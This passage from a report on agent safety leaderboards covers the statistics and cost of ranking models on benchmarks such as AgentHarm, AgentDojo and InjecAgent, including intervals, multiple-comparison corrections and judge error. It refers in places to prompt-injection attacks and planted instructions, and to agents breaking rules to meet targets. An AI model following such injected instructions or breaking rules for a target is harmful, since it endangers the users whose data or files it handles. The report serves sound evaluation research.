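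Picking the leading models favours lucky scores, just as picking the most effective attack does. With ten equally safe models, the best first score would be about 3.3 points too good on average, and averaging it with four new runs would still leave a bias of about 0.7 points. The builder can remove this bias by using the first run only to select models and the four new runs to calculate the published score. The standard error then rises only slightly, from 0.9 points to 1.1.

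Screening with the wrong attack is a more serious risk for a safety leaderboard. In BrowseSafe++, a builder who used the original attacks to pick the three safest of the seven agents would have kept GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 5, which was by far the most resistant to adapted attacks, would not have reached the second stage. More runs of the original attacks would not have prevented this. The screen needs to include some of the stronger, adapted attacks, even if only on a few tasks.

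### Stopping when the score is precise enough

A program can check the results as they arrive and stop when more data would add little, instead of fixing two stages in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a free package from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. After each batch, it calculates a 97% credible interval, the range that has a 97% chance of containing the true score under the package's statistical model. By default, it stops testing a model on a task set when this interval is less than five points wide. It applies a similar rule to repeated trials of a single item. A fallback rule stops the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

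Pilditch tested the package on nine combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, none of which involved agents. Each had about 200 items and ten trials per item. The package would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points. Within each scoring method, it would have removed the smallest share of trials for models with mid-range scores, because their results vary most.

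Part of the saving comes from the generous starting plan, and Pilditch acknowledges that a builder who had planned one or two runs per task would save less. The fallback rule can also stop a test before it reaches the target precision. GPT-4o answered about half of one set of science questions correctly, and optstop kept about 810 of the 1,980 trials. Even if all 810 were independent, a 97% interval would be 7.6 points wide, so the fallback rule probably ended the test. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

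The main difficulty for safety tests is that the interval around a low rate narrows after few trials. At a true attack success rate of 2%, it narrows to five points after about 150 independent trials. Only about three of those attacks would have succeeded, far too few to tell a 2% rate from 1% or 4%. As a safeguard, Pilditch's package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated rate is below 1%. At a true rate of 0.5%, stopping would then take roughly 940 trials. The main experiment never triggered this safeguard, because its lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. An agent at 2% is also above the 1% threshold, so anyone building a safety test should raise the threshold or set a much narrower target, and should expect to save less.

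The order of tasks also matters, because if the easy attacks come first, the program may stop before it reaches the strong ones. The evaluation software that optstop works with can shuffle the tasks, but doesn't by default.

### Shorter rollouts

Because an agent rereads its history at every step, the last steps of a rollout are the most expensive. In the earlier GPT-5 example, a limit of 20 steps instead of 40 would cut the cost of a long rollout from $1.73 to $0.49. But an agent that would have opened a poisoned file at step 25 never reaches the attack, and the benchmark records a safe result. The limit also favours agents that do less in each step.

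A time limit has similar effects. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide, describes an audit of the capability benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which moving OpenAI models from the codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered their accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when agents had more time per task, so the time limit accounted for much of it. In a safety test, the scaffold that ran out of time might have looked safer.

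*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a prediction of whether the agent will succeed. It trains two small classifiers on more than 21,000 finished rollouts from other agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. Their inputs include repeated edits, error messages, test results and, where the benchmark provides a correct solution, how closely the agent's work resembles it. The classifiers update their estimates after every step. If either estimate is high enough, the program ends the rollout and records the predicted result.

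On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, this method ended about 35% of rollouts early and predicted 95% of those results correctly. It removed 26% of the steps and 33% of the input tokens. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average, and the rank correlation with the full leaderboard was 0.991 for 16 agents. On two other capability benchmarks, it removed 13% to 25% of the steps, with rank correlations of at least 0.959.

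These results don't carry over easily to safety. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent makes the correct one-line change to a program at step 23 and spends the remaining 22 steps testing it. Those steps add nothing to a coding score, but in a safety test the agent could read a planted instruction or delete somebody's files during them. Rare harms also make a classifier's accuracy misleading. If attacks succeed 2% of the time, a classifier that always predicts a safe result is right 98% of the time but misses every successful attack. An average error of 1.1 points would be more than half of that 2% success rate.

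The builder can avoid most of this risk by stopping a rollout only after harm has occurred. If an attack counts as successful once the agent sends a password to a stranger, later steps can't change the attack success rate. They do affect whether the agent finishes the user's task, and in AgentHarm they can add partial credit, so this method suits only a yes-or-no safety score. It also saves nothing on safe rollouts, which have to run to the end.

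### Cheaper judges

Switching to a cheaper judge saves much only when a long rubric makes the judge read each transcript many times.

A cheap judge's mistakes can change the order of models, especially at low attack success rates. If the true rate is p, the judge misses a share m of successful attacks, and it wrongly flags a share f of safe rollouts, the measured rate is:

p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

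Suppose 2% of model A's rollouts and 4% of model B's are unsafe, and the judge misses 20% of the unsafe rollouts for both. It also wrongly flags 7% of A's safe rollouts but only 5% of B's, perhaps because A writes longer messages. A then scores 8.5% and B scores 8.0%, so B ranks first even though it is less safe. More runs would make this wrong order look more certain.

Price is not always a good guide to a judge's quality. Li and colleagues report that Agent-SafetyBench, a test with 2,000 cases, uses a small judge model trained for the job that beat the much larger GPT-4o by 15% at judging safety. Without such a judge, the builder can save money by having a cheap model read every transcript and a stronger one read only the flagged transcripts and a random tenth of the rest. If the cheap judge flags 8% of transcripts, the stronger one reads about 17%. The random tenth is needed to estimate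 how many successful attacks the cheap judge missed.

Grading with ordinary code is cheaper still, but the code can check the wrong thing. The Hugging Face guide builds a small capability test in which an agent measures defects in graphene by fitting curves to the peaks in a light spectrum. According to PyTorchKR, a script that skipped the fitting and read off the peak heights got the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks. The guide then added a check on the fitted curves. In the logs, 11 of 13 failed rollouts by gpt-oss-120b had produced no results file, and only two had a bad fit. A safety judge that looked for harmful content in a file would have marked those 11 rollouts safe.

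### Simulated tools

Real software is expensive to install, reset and isolate, so many benchmark builders imitate it. Li and colleagues sort 40 agent safety benchmarks by how realistic their environments are. They classify 34 as "sandboxed", meaning isolated environments in which agents often call made-up tools, such as AgentHarm's. Of the other six, four run real tools in containers, one uses live systems, and one uses a language model to simulate the tools. This report uses "sandboxed" more broadly, to include the containers.

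Even the total of five benchmarks with containers or live systems is probably too high, because one of the four container benchmarks, AgentDojo, simulates its bank, email and travel services.

The ToolEmu benchmark saves time by having a language model imitate the tools. Li and colleagues report that testing takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be realistic, so nearly a third may have come from the imitation. Simulated tools with fixed behavior are more repeatable, but they can't produce harms that their programmers didn't expect. For example, an agent can't delete a folder if the simulated file system has no command for it.

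Li and colleagues argue that less realistic environments make agents look safer. They point out that OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, reports unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks, while ToolEmu, which simulates its tools, reports a failure rate of 23.9%. This comparison is weak evidence, because the benchmarks have different tasks and agents, and the ToolEmu figure is for its safest agent. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks in both kinds of environment. A builder can run this test with perhaps five models and 30 tasks to check that simulated tools don't change the ranking before using them for the whole leaderboard.

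### Sharing results

Several groups often pay for nearly the same test. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university team, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks, because the earlier groups published only a total score. Suppose someone building a leaderboard wants to cover 20 models and finds complete results for 12 of them with the right scaffold and attack settings. Running the missing eight and repeating two of the 12 as a check takes ten models' worth of runs instead of 20, which halves the bill.

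The EvalEval Coalition created Every Eval Ever, a common format for evaluation results, to make them easier to reuse. It includes programs that check the files and convert results from widely used testing software. Hugging Face's article claims that reusing each expensive result twice would save more than all compression methods combined, but it gives no calculation, and its writers belong to the coalition. Reuse is still a sound way to cut costs, since a reused result costs almost nothing and leaves out no tasks.

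Results for each task are much more useful than totals. Ndzomga could study the difficulty filter only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish per-task results. He asks every leaderboard to provide a simple file with a row for each agent and task, listing the outcome, scaffold, model and submission date. A safety leaderboard should add the attack setting, run number, token counts and judge version. With full rollout logs, another team can try a new judge without paying for new rollouts. Kapoor and Stroebl released all of HAL's logs for this kind of reuse.

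Safety logs are riskier to publish because they can contain working attacks. Princeton University encrypts HAL's logs to keep automated programs from collecting them as training data, though anyone can download the decryption script. This is reasonable protection for a capability benchmark, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from copying a successful prompt, or a developer from training a model to resist exactly those prompts. A safety builder could publish the outcome of every task and give the attack text only to researchers who ask for it. The guide summarised by PyTorchKR similarly gives separate advice on what to publish and what to protect for tasks, environments, judging code, logs and results.

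Builders can also share software. In the November guide, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) recommends starting from existing tasks, environments and tools, so that builders can spend their time on expert knowledge and on checking that the test works. In a companion article, *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) describes running six open models on a long engineering benchmark entirely on Hugging Face's machines, including the sandboxes and logs. This can reduce the engineering cost, but somebody still has to pay for the model's tokens and the machines.

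### Credits from developers

Developers can remove much of the token bill by giving a leaderboard free credits to use their models. HAL acknowledges such credits from OpenAI and Google on its home page. Its other funding comes from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and three programmes at Princeton. HAL describes itself as a third-party leaderboard, yet two of the companies whose models it ranks have helped pay for the tests.

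There is no sign that companies got good scores by giving credits. The top-three lists on the home page have 27 places. Models from Anthropic, which is not among the credit donors thanked on the page, hold 16. OpenAI's models hold the other 11, and Google's hold none. But these rankings are little help in judging which models HAL's team could afford to include or how often it could repeat their runs.

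The pressure could be stronger for a safety leaderboard, because a bad result can embarrass the company that provides the credits. The company could decline to renew them, so a builder who depends on them might hesitate to add a more damaging attack. The company can also identify the evaluation's requests by the credited account, and could in principle apply stricter filters to them.

The builder can limit these risks by fixing the tasks, attacks and number of runs before asking for credits, and by accepting credits only if the company has no say over publication. Every model should get the same number of runs, whether or not its developer contributes. Repeating a small random sample of tasks through an ordinary paid account would help show whether the company treats the evaluation differently. 200 ten-step rollouts would cost about $30 at the GPT-5 prices used earlier.

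## Deciding which differences in a ranking are real

Sorting a column of scores always produces an order, even if every model is equally safe. A leaderboard builder therefore has to work out which parts of that order would stay the same with different tasks or another round of runs. The builder does this by putting an interval on each score, testing the differences between pairs of models on the tasks they share, and correcting for the number of tests. The builder can then publish tiers, or a range of ranks for each model, instead of a single order.

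### Intervals, and why overlap is not a test

A leaderboard should state what kind of uncertainty each interval measures. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, reports three kinds separately. The interval on its public leaderboard covers the change to expect from a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. A second interval covers only variation between runs of the same tasks, and paired tests are used to support any claim about rank. The run-to-run interval extends 1.96 × s/√5 on either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the five run scores. The multiplier 1.96 is correct only if the standard deviation is known exactly. When it is estimated from five runs, the multiplier should be 2.78, so these intervals are about 30% too narrow.

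Low attack success rates need a different formula for the confidence interval. If no attack succeeds in 50 cases, the usual standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Wilson's method, which Li and colleagues used in their comparison of safety benchmarks, gives an interval from 0% to 7%.

Two models can sometimes be told apart even when their intervals overlap, though readers who compare the intervals by eye often conclude otherwise. In *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from records of agents in real use, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% of cases across 107 benchmarks (interval 28.7 to 38.2) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3% (24.8 to 34.0). Each interval contains the other model's score, yet the difference of 4.2 points has an interval of 1.7 to 6.6, which excludes zero.

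This is the effect of pairing, since both models attempted the same benchmarks. If the scores had come from separate benchmarks, the interval for the difference would run from about −2.4 to 10.8. The standard error of a paired difference is:

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results across tasks. The published intervals imply that r was about 0.86 in this case. Miller recommends publishing the differences, their standard errors and these correlations, so readers don't have to guess.

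Two scores can differ significantly even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap, including when the scores come from different tasks. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 2.77 is enough for a significant difference. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though the p-value for the difference is 0.03. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.) If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, before any correction for multiple tests.

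### Correcting for many comparisons

If all 20 models on a leaderboard were equally safe, testing each of the 190 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 9.5 false differences on average. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false difference to 5%. The builder sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/190, the second with 0.05/189, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The first comparison therefore needs a gap of about 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96.

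The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that someone comparing two models chosen in advance can use a single uncorrected test. Declaring an overall winner requires comparing the leader with every other model, which means 19 tests on a 20-model leaderboard.

Huang applied this reasoning to the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, giving each software project equal weight. Huang counted a difference as settled only if it was at least two points and its interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs, 39 failed this test, and the result for another depended on how much weight each project received. After a correction for all 45 comparisons, no interval excluded zero. All six pairs among four comparable agents on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, were also unsettled. The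 agents in an unsettled pair may still differ, but the available tasks are not enough to establish which is better.

The two-point margin keeps trivial differences on very large benchmarks from affecting the ranking. Huang applied it to the estimated gap. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes a stricter version that tests whether the true difference exceeds the margin. A fixed margin in points suits a capability score better than an attack success rate. With a two-point margin, a model that gives in to 0.5% of attacks would count as equivalent to one that gives in to 2.4%, even though attacks on the second succeed almost five times as often. A safety leaderboard could set the margin as a ratio, such as 1.5 times the lower rate.

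### From tests to ranges of ranks

The pairwise tests give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that tested as significantly safer. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that tested as significantly less safe. In a ranking of ten models, a model with two significantly safer models and five significantly less safe ones has a range of 3 to 5.

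Resampling, also called bootstrapping, can also give a range for each model's rank. Shang and colleagues used it to put intervals on unsafe rates. A program randomly draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, with replacement, and ranks all the models again using their existing results on those tasks. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ranks is its range. If the tasks are variants of a few scenarios, the program should draw whole scenarios, as Shang and colleagues did.

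The program can also draw runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) draws problems from a code benchmark and then draws runs within each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7% and came first in 57% of the resamples, while o4-mini scored 86.1% and came first in 35%. Both had a rank range of 1 to 3. Only three of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models had a settled order, compared with three or four when only problems were drawn.

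The difference is small because each task's average already contains its run-to-run noise. Resampling tasks is therefore enough for a claim about similar tasks, and resampling runs as well counts some of the noise twice. A claim about these exact tasks requires keeping every task and resampling only the runs. This method works only with more than one run per task, and with five runs it understates the run-to-run variance by about a fifth.

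Ordinary resampling (the bootstrap) gives rank ranges that are too narrow when models are equally good. Suppose ten models are equally safe and one was lucky on the original tasks. Every resample draws from those same results, so the lucky model keeps ranking near the top, and its range leaves out lower places that it could equally hold. In simulations with tied models in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges from pairwise tests. The pairwise method is therefore the safer default for a leaderboard with many similar models.

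*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) deals with ties by repeatedly drawing samples with fewer tasks than the benchmark contains, for instance 268 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Smaller samples are noisier, so the luck in the original scores matters less. Two of the benchmark's 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%.

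Xu and colleagues then group entries into tiers. Starting from the top, they add each entry to the current tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. This puts 13 entries in the top tier. These entries are not necessarily equal, since the leaders have ranges of 1 to 6 and the entries tied for ninth have ranges of 5 to 21. The tier's size also depends on what share of the resampled ranks each range covers, which few readers will notice. The ranges here cover 80%, and with 95% the top tier would have 24 entries. Publishing each model's range beside its tier avoids both problems.

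The leader's score is also likely to be too high, because luck helps a model reach the top. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess at 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than this. On the airline part of τ²-bench, which has only 50 tasks, the estimated excess is 3.1 points, and five of the seven models share the top tier. These calculations use published results and leave out the variation that new runs would add.

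Every method depends on what the builder counts as one unit of evidence. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty*, Neuhof and Benjamini analysed 15 models on the knowledge test MMLU, using 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted each combination of question and wording separately, every model had a definite rank. When they used subjects as units, the ranges of possible ranks widened, and three models could have been fourth. For a safety benchmark, the unit should usually be the scenario or the attacker's goal.

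### HAL's AgentHarm results

HAL's page *AgentHarm Benchmark* is out of date, with six models from 2024 run once each, but it is small enough to work through by hand. The page doesn't give the number of tasks. It is probably 176, because the refusal rates are all whole multiples of 1/176; for example, 16.48% is 29 out of 176. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) also counts 176 cases, made from 44 harmful scenarios in four versions each. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a public test set of 264, which doesn't fit HAL's refusal rates.

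For a score m between 0 and 1, the standard error on 176 independent tasks is at most √(m × (1 − m)/176). The table uses this maximum to calculate the intervals. It also lists the ranks that remain possible after comparing all 15 pairs with Holm's correction.

| Model | Harm score | Standard error, at most | 95% interval | Ranks, 176 independent tasks | Ranks, 44 independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
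| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 2.0 | 3.6–11.4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.6% | 2.4 | 6.9–16.4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| o1 | 13.9% | 2.6 | 8.8–19.0 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| o1-mini | 15.0% | 2.7 | 9.7–20.2 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 3.8 | 39.2–54.0 | 5 | 5–6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.0% | 3.7 | 53.8–68.2 | 6 | 5–6 |

The published totals don't establish any order among the first four. Llama's lead over o1-mini has a p-value of 0.025, which would look significant in a test of that pair alone. Holm's method requires 0.0083 at that step, so the difference isn't significant. The gap between o1-mini and GPT-4o is almost seven standard errors and remains clear under every assumption in the table.

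The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is harder to judge. Their intervals just overlap, but if all 176 tasks are independent, the p-value is 0.006, slightly below the 0.0071 that Holm's method requires. If the four versions of each scenario always get the same result, HAL has only 44 independent results, so the standard errors double and the p-value rises to 0.17. The true dependence between versions is probably somewhere in between, and even a slight dependence would push the p-value above 0.0071.

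These standard errors are upper limits if the tasks are independent, because partial credit makes scores less spread out than all-or-nothing results. Llama's standard error could be as low as 1.1 points, and its lead over o1-mini would then be clear if the tasks were independent. Grouping versions of the same scenario could make that lead unclear, while comparing the models task by task could make the estimated differences more precise. HAL publishes its logs, so anyone can calculate the per-task differences, group them by scenario and replace these limits with actual values without paying for another rollout.

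More runs would be inexpensive too. One pass through the harmful and benign tasks with all six models cost $113, so five passes would cost about $570 at the same prices. But they would still cover only 44 scenarios.

Llama completed only 27% of the benign tasks, so its first place isn't a sign of safety, whatever statistical correction is applied. The next-lowest model, o1-mini, completed 60%, a gap of 6.5 standard errors. Llama's lead over o1-mini on harmful tasks is 2.2 standard errors. The evidence that Llama was the least capable of the six models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was the safest.

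### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Testing differences within one benchmark doesn't show whether another benchmark would rank the models in the same order. Li and colleagues examined this in the 12-model comparison described earlier, in which Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was only 0.10. Besides AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, they used ODCV-Bench, in which agents have an incentive to break rules to meet a performance target. The table shows the percentage of unsafe results for seven of the models, so lower is safer.

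| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |
| *Cases per model* | *50* | *250* | *50* | *78–80* |

To calculate W, we add up each model's ranks on all the benchmarks. If the rankings agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals are all close to the average. With m benchmarks and n models:

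W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score, so the calculation covers 11 models and the average total is 24. Four identical rankings would give totals from 4 to 44 and a W of 1. Grok ranks last on three benchmarks and first on AgentDojo, for a total of 34.

Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.94, which means that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Recalculating W from their rounded scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties (p about 0.67). The difference may come from rounding or how they handled ties. All three W values are below 0.25, the average for four unrelated rankings.

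Li and colleagues say the result is consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent dimensions of safety. Their best evidence is that AgentDojo's rankings are similar across four of its environments. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, so the order is unlikely to be noise. Grok's results also can't be due to chance, because its intervals are far from most other models' on both AgentHarm and AgentDojo.

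Apart from Grok's position, much of the AgentHarm ranking may be noise. The other ten models scored between 4% and 20%, which is 2 to 10 unsafe cases out of 50. If they all had the same true rate and their results were independent, a spread at least this wide would occur about 9% of the time. InjecAgent provides even less information, since ten of the 11 models scored zero. With that many ties, W without the tie correction could not have exceeded about 0.67, even if the other three rankings had been identical.

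The test could also easily miss a real but moderate agreement. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.28 between benchmarks. A high p-value means the test failed to detect agreement, which is much weaker than evidence that the benchmarks are independent.

The AgentDojo column may also be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus a "security" score, which would reverse every result if the software recorded a successful attack as 1 in that score. The column shows attacks succeeding every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet these models resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks. None of the six standard attacks that Chen, Zhang and Tramèr ran on AgentDojo succeeded more than 24% of the time, even against older models. Li and colleagues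 argue that the 100% scores are genuine because capable agents follow all instructions and the ranking is consistent across environments, but a reversed scale would produce an equally consistent ranking.

Reversing the column would raise W from 0.19 to 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01, and Grok would rank last on all four benchmarks. The published summary isn't enough to tell whether the column was reversed, but reading the transcripts of a few AgentDojo rollouts from Claude Opus 4.6 would settle it.

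If the column is correct, the next step is to measure how well each benchmark's ranking repeats. A builder can split the cases into random halves, keeping variants of the same case together, and rank the models on each half. If the halves of one benchmark correlate at 0.9 while different benchmarks correlate near zero, the benchmarks are measuring different things. Low agreement between benchmarks is only weak evidence of this if the halves barely agree. Noise multiplies the true correlation by √(a × b), where a and b are the reliabilities of the two benchmarks. Without Grok, the scores imply reliabilities of about 0.4 for AgentHarm and at most 0.7 for ODCV-Bench, so a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.3.

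More cases would also help, since Li and colleagues used only a small part of AgentHarm's 176 public cases and InjecAgent's 1,054. InjecAgent would need stronger attacks too, because a thousand more failed attacks would leave most models tied near zero. Wang and colleagues ran 300 InjecAgent cases per model and found a correlation of −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm on 18 models, so some of the disagreement between benchmarks is probably real. That is a good reason to keep the scores in separate columns, though the W of 0.10 is weak support for doing so until someone checks the AgentDojo results.

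### A reader's check

A reader can check any leaderboard for the information needed to judge its order. The last column applies the check to HAL's AgentHarm page.

| Check | What to look for | HAL's AgentHarm page |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Number per model and the spread between them | One run per model |
| Tasks | Number of tasks and of separate scenarios | Not stated; 176 and 44 from other evidence |
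| Intervals | How the builder calculated them, and what counts as one unit | None |
| Scaffold | Name, version and tool settings | Not in the results table |
| Attack settings | Type of attack and number of attempts | Not in the results table |
| Missing cells | A reason for each gap | Six models, no reasons for omissions |
| Dates | When each test ran and when the page last changed | No test dates; newest model from December 2024 |
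| Cost | Dollars and tokens per run | $0.11 to $17.42 on harmful tasks |

According to HAL's page, its "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores across runs, where several runs exist. That label can mislead because, unlike a real confidence interval, the range doesn't narrow as HAL adds runs. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) says benchmarks for security agents should report the worst result and the frequency of critical failures as well as the average. An agent that leaks a password in one run out of 20 can still have an excellent average.

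The scaffold row should include the mode the agent ran in. Huang found that o4-mini's success rate on τ²-bench's telecom tasks ranged from 42% to 99% across four modes, a difference far larger than most gaps between models. The judge should also be checked. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent rollouts, human experts rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most successful agent, but a GPT-4o mini judge ranked GPT-4o first.

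Li and colleagues propose a minimum standard of eight items that every agent safety benchmark should report:

- who or what threatens safety, and how much authority the agent has
- how realistic the environment is
- a measure that combines safety and usefulness
- how often agents refuse harmless tasks
- harm scores weighted by severity
- variation between runs, with 95% intervals
- how someone checked the language-model judge, if there is one
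- how strongly safety scores correlate with general capability

The severity item fills a gap, because only two of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' survey weight harm by severity. Without that weighting, an attack success rate counts an unnecessary notification the same as a large payment to a thief. The standard is for benchmarks, so it doesn't cover missing cells, test dates or costs, which a leaderboard also needs to report. Their own comparison gives intervals based on the number of cases but doesn't report variation between runs.

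When a page gives only scores and the number of tasks, readers can still estimate roughly how large a gap between two models must be to be significant. For yes-or-no results near a rate m on n separate scenarios, the gap must be about 2.8 × √(m × (1 − m)/n) without pairing. At an attack success rate of 20% on 100 scenarios, that is about 11 percentage points.
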